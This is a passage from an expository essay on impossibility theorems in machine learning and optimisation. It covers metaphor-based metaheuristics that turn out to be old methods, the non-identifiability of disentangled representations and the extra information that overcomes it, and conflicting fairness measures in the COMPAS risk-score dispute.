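The argument from variety also assumes that the new methods differ from the old ones. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues rewrote six heavily cited algorithms in ordinary mathematical terms and found that five of them (grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly and bat) were variants of particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995. In a particle swarm, many candidate solutions move at the same time, and each is drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point its neighbours have found.

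The bat algorithm closely matches older methods. It moves solutions using the standard particle swarm rule, with one setting fixed at 1 and the pull towards each solution's own best point switched off. Its way of accepting new solutions comes from simulated annealing. The antlion algorithm is an evolution strategy, which mixes solutions, perturbs them at random and keeps the best, and it closely matches a version published roughly 35 years earlier. The antlion algorithm's elaborate simulation of wandering ants has the same effect as adding normally distributed noise, but is slower.

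By June 2022 the six papers had about 27,900 citations on Google Scholar. Their algorithms are not a random sample, so they don't show what share of all such algorithms are copies. But they are among the most popular, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions about harmony search, intelligent water drops and several more.

### Attempts at correction

Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, warned of a "tsunami" of supposedly novel methods that threatened the field's scientific rigour. McDermott's later paper advises researchers to ignore the theorem as long as they make claims only about problems that people actually want to solve. McDermott argues that such problems can generally be expected to have structure, because evolution is itself a kind of search and could not have produced anyone to pose them in a universe without regularities. This is a fair reason to expect standard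 methods to beat random search, but that is a low bar, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two standard methods. McDermott adds that nobody should use these arguments to excuse presenting old algorithms as new.

McDermott does credit the theorem with ending the mistaken idea that a robust method could beat random search on every possible problem. Before the theorem, a well-known textbook illustrated this idea with a diagram, but a researcher who claimed it today would not be taken seriously.

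Several journals have tightened their rules on metaphor. In its *Policies on Heuristic Search*, the Journal of Heuristics requires authors to restate their methods without metaphor and forbids them to use metaphors to "window dress" those methods. The journal nevertheless printed a paper called "Flying elephants", which its editor attributed to a misunderstanding with guest editors. In a call for papers with a March 2025 deadline, EURO, the association of European operational research societies, warned that two journals were not interested in "metaphor-based or bestial metaheuristics".

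Authors can go elsewhere, however. Campelo and Aranha, in *Sharks, Zombies and Volleyball*, found that many of these methods first appeared in applications journals, especially in engineering, where reviewers may know less about optimisation. One journal of biomedical informatics published a "COVID-19 optimization algorithm" that had nothing to do with treating or tracking the disease. Campelo and Aranha mainly blame the pressure to publish. The six researchers who appear most often in their catalogue had each created between six and ten methods. Pressure to publish seems to explain the number of new methods better than a misunderstanding of the theorem does, particularly as most of the papers in the 2022 sample never mentioned it. If so, correcting the misunderstanding will remove an excuse for these papers but probably won't prevent many of them.

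Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, in *Beyond metaphors* (2026), want the field to stop designing algorithms by hand and instead break known methods into interchangeable parts, then let software search for the combination that works best on a given class of problems. Large language models can also write new algorithms, some of which have beaten leading methods. Automated design follows Wolpert and Macready's advice to match the algorithm to the problem, but a language model could just as easily produce near-duplicates, and faster than people do.

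There is no good evidence that new metaphors are appearing more slowly. Campelo and Aranha's catalogue lists a few a year from 2000 to 2008, more than one a month from 2009 to 2013, and about two a month after 2014. They attribute a fall in 2020 to delays in recording new entries. More than 90 researchers later signed an open letter asking editors to act, but according to *Beyond metaphors* the number of metaphor-based algorithms has "continued to grow steadily" since then, to over 500. That paper gives no yearly figures, and its authors are prominent critics of the trend. In the 2022 sample, only 21 of the 111 papers introduced a new metaphor and most of the rest modified algorithms that already had one, which suggests that the kind of paper being published may be changing.

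## "The theorem names the missing information": recovering hidden factors from data

A picture of a toy car may have thousands of pixels, but a few facts determine most of them, such as which car it is, which way it faces and how high the camera is. Researchers call these facts factors of variation. A disentangled representation is a short list of numbers, computed from the picture, in which each number depends on only one factor, so turning the car changes only one number.

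Before 2019, many researchers hoped that neural networks could learn lists of numbers describing the hidden factors in unlabelled pictures. They expected these numbers to be easy to interpret and to help programs learn new tasks from fewer examples. A theorem then showed that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the factors. Researchers used the theorem's proof to work out what extra information would get around it, and they proved new theorems about how much that information reveals. Many inventors of optimisation algorithms, by contrast, had cited their field's impossibility theorem without using its proof. The theory of recovering hidden factors has advanced well, but its applications have been much less successful.

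### What unlabelled pictures leave open

Most of the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An encoder network turns a picture into a few numbers and adds random noise to them, and a decoder network redraws the picture from the result. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises the encoder when its numbers deviate from a fixed distribution, usually independent bell curves (Gaussians) with mean 0 and variance 1. The β-VAE strengthens this penalty, in the hope that limiting how much information the numbers can carry will make the network use one number for each factor.

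Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can recover the hidden factors from arbitrary data. They showed that if two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d generate the data, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every original factor.

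Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the size of a square and z₂ its brightness, in units that make both of them independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new coordinate has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because u₁ and u₂ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, just like z₁ and z₂. A decoder for z can be turned into one for u by rotating u back to z before drawing, and the two decoders produce the same distribution of pictures. But when a square grows without getting brighter, only z₁ changes, while u₁ and u₂ both change. A representation that separates z₁ from z₂ therefore mixes u₁ and u₂, and we can't tell from any number of pictures which pair is the true one.

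Rotation alone works only for Gaussian factors, but the theorem also covers other distributions. For those, one can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

Seeing size and brightness as more natural than their sum and difference is an inductive bias, and the network has it only if somebody builds it in or it gets there by luck. Locatello and colleagues wrote that real data may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit, so the task need not be hopeless in practice.

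### The theorem of 1999

A very similar result was almost twenty years old by then. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones at a party. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the field's old rotation problem. Nobody can undo a rotation of Gaussian factors, but when the mixing is linear, non-Gaussian factors solve the problem. If two independent factors are spread evenly over a square, a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards the middle. The rotated coordinates are therefore visibly dependent.

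Nonlinear mixing destroys this clue. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing can be any function, and they published the full paper the next year. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any measurement can pass as one of the hidden "independent components", because one can always combine it with a second measurement to construct a function that is independent of it. For example, people's weight percentiles among others of the same height are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height therefore passes as an independent component, and by the same argument so does weight.

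Some of the people who carried on almost certainly knew about the theorem. Lappalainen and Honkela (2000), in *Bayesian Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis by Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, developed a neural network for nonlinear ICA at the Helsinki University of Technology, where Hyvärinen and Pajunen had proved the result. But the theorem allows any mixing function, so it was reasonable to hope that a network with a limited set of functions and some built-in preferences would do better than the worst case.

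The researchers who later built VAEs instead wanted models that fit the data and could generate more of it, which a VAE can do without finding the true factors. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, observe that the disentanglement work that grew out of VAEs offered no proofs that its methods recovered anything. But VAE variants led the disentanglement benchmarks, and researchers whose scores are rising have little reason to look up a theorem from another field. Locatello and colleagues add that the lack of guarantees in nonlinear ICA had partly motivated the search for alternative approaches, so the 1999 result may have led some people to methods that it also covered.

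### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods worked despite the theorem. They trained six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven data sets of simple images with known factors. All six used the same network architecture, and each was run on every data set with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. The team scored the resulting 12,600 models on six measures of disentanglement.

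On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a bad setting often beat one with a good setting if it had a lucky seed and the other had an unlucky one.

Luck would matter less if users could tell which models had separated the factors well, but all six measures of disentanglement require the true factors, which someone with unlabelled data doesn't have. The team tested quantities that can be computed without them, such as the error in reconstructing the images, and found no consistent relation to disentanglement. They then chose settings on one data set and used them on another. A model with the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3 per cent of trials, and in 54.9 per cent when the measure of disentanglement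 changed too. Even with the same data set and measure, the figure was only 80.7 per cent, because the seed still varied.

The promised reduction in the number of examples needed did not appear either. The team trained classifiers on each representation with 100 labelled examples and with 10,000, and divided the first accuracy by the second. More disentangled representations did not reliably have higher ratios. The team cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models were well disentangled. They had also fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths.

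None of these results follow from the theorem, which guarantees only that each method fails on some possible data. The experiment showed that the methods were unreliable on the field's own data sets, which was probably harder to dismiss. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues told practitioners that they knew of no way to tell a good run from a bad one without supervision, and recommended settings where a few labels or some weaker hint is available.

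### Success by accident

Still, some runs did separate the factors, which seems odd because if every rotation is equally good, a network should find the right one only by chance. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives a reason why networks do better than chance. The ideal training objective is the same for every rotation, but the objective that programmers implement is not. They make the encoder add uncorrelated noise to each number, presumably because this is easier to compute.

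Consider a decoder that turns two numbers, x and y, into three pixels with values 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the noise has variance σₓ² in x and σᵧ² in y, the expected squared error in the picture is 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. The penalty in effect holds the product of the two variances constant. If that product is 1, the network minimises the error by encoding x more precisely than y, which gives an error of 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. Rotating x and y by 45 degrees changes the two coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest possible error to about 52.4, so training favours the unrotated numbers.

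To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the noises be correlated. On dSprites, a standard collection of simple shapes, the β-VAE's average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. (A perfect score is 1, so even 0.33 is modest.)

This explains past successes but does not restore the original hope. The preference exists because x affects the picture much more than y does. If two factors have separate and equally large effects, every rotation gives the same loss, at least in the linear case, and the preference disappears. The horizontal and vertical positions of a shape may well be such a pair. So the VAE has a bias that suits some data, as any successful method must under the theorem, but nobody had chosen that bias or checked that it suited the data at hand.

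### Supplying the missing information

Researchers have found several kinds of information that distinguish the true factors from the rotated ones. The example of the square with varying size and brightness shows how they work.

One kind of missing information is a second picture. Neighbouring frames of a video usually differ in only a few factors. If the square grows between two frames and its brightness stays the same, z₁ changes and z₂ does not, but both rotated coordinates change, so a network that has to explain the pair by changing a single number cannot use them. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a theorem. The number of factors that changed must be known and must be the same for every pair, but which ones changed can be unknown. The sets of unchanged factors must also vary enough that each factor is sometimes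 the only one that two such sets share. With unlimited data and a smooth, reversible process for making the pictures, each learned number then corresponds to exactly one true factor. The order and scale remain unknown, so size might come out third on the list and as a logarithm, which is usually harmless.

In practice the number of changes is unknown too. The team's algorithm encodes both pictures, measures how much each number in the encoding differs between them, and treats a number as unchanged if its difference is less than halfway between the smallest and largest differences. It then averages the unchanged numbers across the pair. In a study of 15,000 models on five data sets, including one of a real robot arm, networks trained on pairs clearly outperformed unsupervised ones. The team could pick good models without labels by how accurately they redrew the pairs. Better models also helped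 with later tasks, such as recognising shapes when the training objects were all one colour and the test objects were other colours.

Those are two of the things that had failed in 2018. But the researchers made the pairs by taking known factors and redrawing some of them, which guaranteed that the pairs had the required structure. They concede that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice. They also found that older methods, which need to be told exactly which factors changed, did worse when this information was incomplete.

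Another kind of information is a label attached to each picture, such as a class, a time or another measurement. Khemakhem and colleagues require the factors to be independent among pictures with the same label, and their distributions to differ enough from label to label. Suppose that size has variance 1 in the morning's pictures and 4 in the afternoon's, while the variance of brightness stays at 1. In the afternoon the rotated coordinates have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent and cannot be the true factors.

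Ruling out every other distortion requires more labels. With n factors, each described by k statistics, the theorem requires nk + 1 suitably different label values, so two factors whose variances change require three. In most cases each factor is then identifiable up to order and scale, as with pairs. An exception occurs when the labels change only the averages of Gaussian factors, because the rotated coordinates are still independent under every label and the ambiguity remains.

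On artificial signals with 40 labelled segments, the method's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE and two disentangling variants failed to find them. Because nobody knows the true factors behind brain scans, the researchers could only compare the connections the method inferred from them with anatomy. They later withdrew one claim, that the theorem extends to discrete data, after finding an error in their proof.

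Time can serve as the label. In 2016 and 2017 Hyvärinen, who had co-written the 1999 theorem, published two methods with Hiroshi Morioka. One trains a network to tell which stretch of a recording a sample came from, which works if the signals' statistics change over time. The other uses each signal's dependence on its own past. In *Publications*, an annotated list, Hyvärinen remarks of this work that, unlike with earlier approaches, they could prove that it recovers the components.

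A related condition, mechanism sparsity, is that each event or action directly affects only a few factors. It excludes the rotated coordinates for the same reason that pairs do, since an action that affects only size would appear to affect both coordinates. If the actions affect different enough sets of factors, each factor becomes identifiable. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this idea to biology, assuming that each intervention on a cell shifts only a few of its hidden processes.

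Many of these theorems assume that the factors are independent, or independent given the label. Real factors often affect one another. The height of the sun, for example, affects both the brightness of a scene and the length of its shadows. Causal representation learning, which grew out of this work, tries to recover both the factors and the causal links between them. The added information usually comes from data collected after an intervention, which changes how a factor arises. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that, in a linear setting, data from at least as many environments as there are factors can identify both the factors and their causal graph, apart from a limited ambiguity.

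The theorems prompted at least some of this work. The methods based on time came before the 2018 theorem, but the single-cell paper traces them to the negative result of 1999, which they answered about 17 years later. The work on pairs was a direct reply to the 2018 theorem. Locatello and colleagues report that research then shifted from unsupervised methods back to partly supervised ones, though they are not neutral observers. Because the proof and the experiment appeared in the same paper, nobody can tell which of them persuaded people. But the new theorems were designed to break the exact symmetry that the old proofs had exploited, and people could not have written them without studying those proofs.

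### Testing the answer on real data

The new theorems also rest on assumptions that can fail. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested methods on a real apparatus with known factors. A lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters into a camera. The experimenter controls the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters. A simple network trained with labels can recover all five factors from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

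They chose one method from each of three families and generated factors that fit each method's assumptions about causes, so that only the real optics could violate its assumptions. They also ran each method on simulated, noise-free data from the same set-up. For the method that relies on interventions, the average correlation with the true factors was 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on simulated ones. Its implementation assumes that the factors fully determine the image, but real cameras add noise, so this false assumption probably explains the lower score on real images.

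The other two failures are harder to explain. A method that combines several views of the same scene recovered the lamp's colours but not the filter angles, even though one of its views was a sensor that measures the angle almost perfectly. A method for time series scored 0.092 on real data, where 1 would be perfect, and only 0.120 on the noise-free simulation, so noise cannot be the main problem. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out too little data or an unsuitable network design, and they had trouble finding public, well-tested code. They conclude that theory is no longer the only bottleneck, although the field has mostly responded to the lack of applications by proving theorems with weaker assumptions. One apparatus and three methods are a small sample, but a method meant for the real world should work on a system as simple as a lamp and two filters.

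Tests of this kind are rare because they need data with known factors. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for using *CausalVerse* (2025), a collection of simulated scenes with between 3 and 129 hidden variables. A high score on simulated data can also mislead. To test the common measures, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built representations of known quality instead of training them. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the most familiar measure, the mean correlation coefficient, gave scores of up to 0.97 to representations that mixed them. Another measure, DCI disentanglement, gave a perfect score for separation after nine of ten factors had disappeared. Every measure they tested failed in at least one common setting.

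The older benchmarks draw each factor independently, so the trouble with correlated factors does not affect the 2018 results. But the 2018 models used ten numbers to represent data with fewer factors, and Joshi and colleagues found distorted scores in that setting too. This is less of a concern because most of the 2018 study's six measures broadly agreed.

Joshi and colleagues also raise a problem that more data cannot solve. A circuit with a resistor has a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A network that finds only temperature and current has therefore captured as much information as one that finds all four. Which list contains the "true" factors depends on how someone wants to use it.

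Nobody seems to have counted how many applied users gave up β-VAEs and similar methods. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), which argues for better theory, describes a field where most advances come from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from tasks made out of unlabelled data. People who just wanted useful features therefore had a good reason to leave the older methods, whether or not they had heard of the theorem. Scientists who want to know what the hidden factors are have the most to gain from identifiability. *Position* lists applications in neuroscience, genomics, climate science and the study of ant colonies, which shows that researchers have tried the methods in these fields but not that laboratories rely on them.

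Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is far from practice. Their main example is SimCLR, a successful method that trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. Its inventors did not use identifiability theory. Later researchers proved that a version of SimCLR recovers the hidden factors, but they had to assume that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the alterations disturb them equally in all directions. Heavy cropping, which SimCLR depends on, does not disturb them equally. Most of the theorems also assume unlimited data and perfectly completed training. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that identifiability guarantees are "not valuable per se", and matter only if they describe what real networks do or help to build theories that do. Critics go further and say that progress comes from more data and computing power, so theorems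 of this kind change little in practice.

One recent response is to set a weaker goal. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes getting the same representation from every training run, up to a simple transformation, from the harder goal of getting the one that matches the real hidden factors. It also allows a margin of error. In experiments, ordinary pretrained models came close to the weaker goal, and ICA could remove the linear mixing that remained between runs. Consistent representations make results easier to reproduce, which also matters to researchers trying to explain a network's internal workings. But runs that share a bias can produce the same wrong answer, and two networks that match perfectly may both have learned the rotated factors.

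## "The theorem forces a choice of values": conflicting measures of fairness

Some US courts use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 an argument over whether one of these scores was racially biased led to two theorems. Each shows that a few reasonable measures of fairness cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. Researchers got around the disentanglement theorem by using extra information, but here extra information removes the conflict only if it makes the predictions perfect. Many people concluded that somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most. Others showed that the measures can all nearly hold at once, though somebody then has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

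### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were only about half as likely to have a low-risk label. (Reoffending here means a new arrest.)

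Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Among defendants labeled high-risk, about the same share of each race reoffended, a property known as predictive parity. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked these claims on ProPublica's data for 6,150 Black and white defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. ProPublica had counted scores above 4 as high risk, and critics preferred a cut-off of 7, but a large gap in error rates remained at 7, so the choice of cut-off didn't explain the disagreement.

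### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that this pattern was no coincidence. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk labels that turn out right. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who don't. In any group,

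FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN(1 − FNR) of them get a high-risk label. For each of these correct labels, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk labels. Dividing the number of wrong high-risk labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent.

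| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the label as their counterparts in group B. Lowering group A's false positive rate to group B's 17 per cent without changing the PPV would mean missing 74 per cent of group A's reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates in this way would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders.

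Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that are probabilities. They set three requirements. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of non-reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of reoffenders.

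Call those two averages x and y. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so for the groups in the table

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the score must predict perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only two exceptions to the theorem. Equal base rates guarantee very little, because the score that is sure to meet all three requirements gives everyone the base rate and so doesn't distinguish between people.

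This theorem is harder to dismiss than the no-free-lunch theorems because its bad cases clearly occur in practice. It applies to any population with unequal base rates and imperfect predictions. Anyone with the records can check both conditions, and both held in Broward County. The proof also covers judges who estimate risk in their heads, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

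Other measures also conflict. Statistical parity requires a score to flag the same share of each group. If both groups in the table had an FPR of 20 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent, the score would flag 40 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore recommends comparing base rates before enforcing statistical parity, which many legal and professional frameworks have adopted. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of fairness criteria and recovers the earlier conflicts as the checklist grows.

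### How equal is equal enough?

Few institutions need two error rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how often the conflict disappears if small differences are acceptable. They used five data sets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh, and an American survey covering subjects such as income and travel. From each, they tried to pick a list of people, as a school might pick pupils for tutoring. A list passed if the ratio between groups was between 0.8 and 1.2 for each of the FPR, the FNR and the PPV. The lists also had to be as accurate as lists chosen without the fairness limits, with about 30 per cent of the people on them wrongly chosen.

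The team tried 32 combinations of a task and a way of grouping people, such as by sex or race. Passing lists existed at every length in 15 combinations, at only some lengths in 14, and at no length in three.

The gap in base rates alone doesn't predict these results. In the Ukrainian-language exam, the base rates were 4.3 per cent for female candidates and 10.7 per cent for male candidates, a gap of about six points, and no list passed. In a task about travel time, the base rates for different racial groups ranged from 49 to 69 per cent, yet lists containing up to 55 per cent of the people passed. Chouldechova's formula partly explains this, because it depends on the odds, p/(1 − p), rather than the difference between base rates. The odds differed by a factor of 2.7 in the exam and 2.4 in the travel task.

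The results are encouraging but have two weaknesses. The computer chose the lists using the true outcomes, so the experiment shows that suitable lists exist, not that anyone could train a model to find them. The test is also lenient for short lists. If a list finds 5 per cent of the people who need help in one group and 10 per cent in the other, the false negative rates are 95 and 90 per cent. Their ratio is close to 1, even though people who need help are twice as likely to get it in the second group.

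The tolerance itself also needs defending. With the base rates in the table, a score could have these figures:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 66% | 55% | 1.20 |
| FNR | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |
| FPR | 20.6% | 17.5% | 1.18 |

It would pass, even though it makes both kinds of error more often in group A. Someone still has to decide whether that is fair, so setting the tolerance for the relaxed requirements is a choice of values.

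COMPAS was not among the five data sets, but the formula gives a rough idea of the result. If white defendants' error rates stayed the same and Black defendants had those same rates, the PPV would be about 59 per cent for white defendants and 70 per cent for Black defendants, just within a tolerance of 1.2. Chouldechova had already pointed out in 2017 that allowing a small difference in PPV between groups allows a wide range of error rates, and suggested that giving up equal PPVs may sometimes be the best option.

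All this may seem to contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that the conflict persists when the requirements hold only approximately. Their result has a precise form. If the three requirements hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or the prediction is within f(ε) of perfect, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For an error of 1 per cent, f is about 0.11. The base rates in the COMPAS data differ by 0.12, so the score would have to be nearly perfect. For an error of 5 per cent, f is already 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for COMPAS. For 20 per cent, f is 0.94, which permits almost anything. The two papers use slightly different measures of fairness, but their findings are compatible. The conflict is severe when equality must be nearly exact, and can disappear at the tolerances Bell and colleagues chose.

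### What exact equality costs

An institution that insists on equal error rates can give each group its own threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with two groups whose base rates are 50 and 30 per cent. With a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, the same as the first group's. This equalises the rates only by wrongly flagging more people in the second group, and nobody in the first group is better off. Two people with the same score can also get different labels because they belong to different groups.

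In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied the option of keeping calibration instead. They proved that a calibrated score, unless it is perfect, can then meet only one further condition, such as equal average scores for non-reoffenders across groups. To meet it, their method makes the score worse for the group it serves better, by replacing the individual scores of a random part of that group with the group's base rate.

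Suppose non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.24 in group A and 0.15 in group B. Group B's base rate is 0.30, so a score with no information would give its non-reoffenders an average of 0.30. Discarding every score in group B would therefore raise their average by 0.15. Matching group A requires a rise of 0.09, so the method has to discard the scores of 60 per cent of group B. If group A's average were 0.35, even discarding every score in group B would not be enough.

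Pleiss and colleagues found this second situation in the COMPAS data. Equalising false positives while keeping calibration would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than uninformative. In income data, they could equalise false negatives between men and women, but doing so widened the gap in false positives. The method had little downside only in a test on heart disease, because the two age groups had started out almost equal on the chosen measure.

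The random method looks perverse, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge, but they proved that no other calibrated method meets the condition with fewer errors if the score for the worse-served group can't be improved. They advise choosing one goal instead of a compromise between the two. They also point out that better data or inputs for the worse-served group would reduce the disparity without harming anyone.

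### Making the base rates equal

Both theorems treat base rates as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) drop this assumption because people may behave differently if they know how an institution will classify them. Their method first equalises the error rates by randomly altering some classifications. It then adjusts the consequences, such as the size of a fine, until both groups offend at the same rate. Once the base rates are equal, the PPVs are equal too.

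The drawback is that two people with the same classification may pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that depend on income, which some institutions already use. They also find a broad set of cases in which equal consequences and all the other conditions hold at once, though not in general. The approach works only if people respond to incentives and the institution can predict how, so it suits tax audits better than tests for an inherited disease.

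### Which measure matters more?

Some philosophers and lawyers accept the conflict and argue that one side of the COMPAS dispute had the better measure.

The main practical argument for calibration is that without it, a score of 7 could mean a higher risk for one race than for another, which would give a judge a reason to take race into account when interpreting it. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel add that error rates depend on people whom the decision hardly concerns. Suppose 500 people in group A do not reoffend, and 200 of them were scored as high risk, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. If the police start arresting people in the group for trivial offences, and this adds 500 people who all get low scores and never reoffend, the rate falls to 20 per cent, although the scoring method has not changed.

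This is a strong objection to defining fairness by error rates, but calibration would also make a poor definition. A score that gives everyone in group A 0.5 and everyone in group B 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, even though it depends only on a person's group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibration is not sufficient and want decision-makers to weigh the costs and benefits of each action.

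The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that unequal error rates have no bearing on fairness. His argument uses a predictor that has all the information there is. People in two rooms each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor predicts heads if the printed chance is above one half. It doesn't use the room someone is in, so it seems perfectly fair.

Suppose room A has 12 coins with a 0.75 chance of landing heads and eight with a 0.125 chance, while room B has ten with a 0.6 chance and ten with a 0.4 chance. On average ten coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictor wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten coins that land tails in room A and four of the ten in room B. It misses one of the ten heads in room A and four in room B. The PPVs also differ, at 75 and 60 per cent, and only calibration holds in both rooms.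 Since the predictor is fair, Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require any of the other measures. Robert Long similarly argues that a fair procedure requires calibration but not equal error rates.

The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it is much less convincing as a reason to ignore them, because it leaves out most of what people worry about in real scores. Nobody has perfect information about defendants, and what an institution knows about each group depends on what it chose to collect. If someone rubbed the labels off the coins in room B, the predictor could give everyone there a score of 0.5 and remain calibrated. Comparing error rates could reveal that the scores now contained no information about the individuals in that room, which checking calibration would not. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro argue that requiring equal error rates gives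 institutions a reason to collect better data on the people they predict badly.

In the coin example, everyone can also see the outcomes. Chouldechova warns that COMPAS's test data record arrests, while many crimes never lead to one. According to FBI figures, the police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If they catch offenders from one group more often, both the base rates and the apparent calibration may be misleading. This problem also affects measured error rates, so it doesn't favour either side, but it weakens any argument that assumes we know the predictor is right.

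Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, has a different objection to calibration, which is that it concerns what someone should believe, while fairness concerns what they do. Nothing happens to the people in Hedden's rooms, whereas a defendant with a high-risk label may go to jail. Hellman prefers to compare false positives with false negatives, because the ratio between them indicates how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. If the ratio differs between groups, the decision-maker may be more willing to jail innocent people from one of them.

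Even this measure requires a choice between error counts and error rates. In the first table, the score wrongly flags 200 people in group A and misses 200, and in group B it wrongly flags 120 and misses 120. The ratio of the counts is 1 in both groups, so there is no sign of unequal treatment. But the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B.

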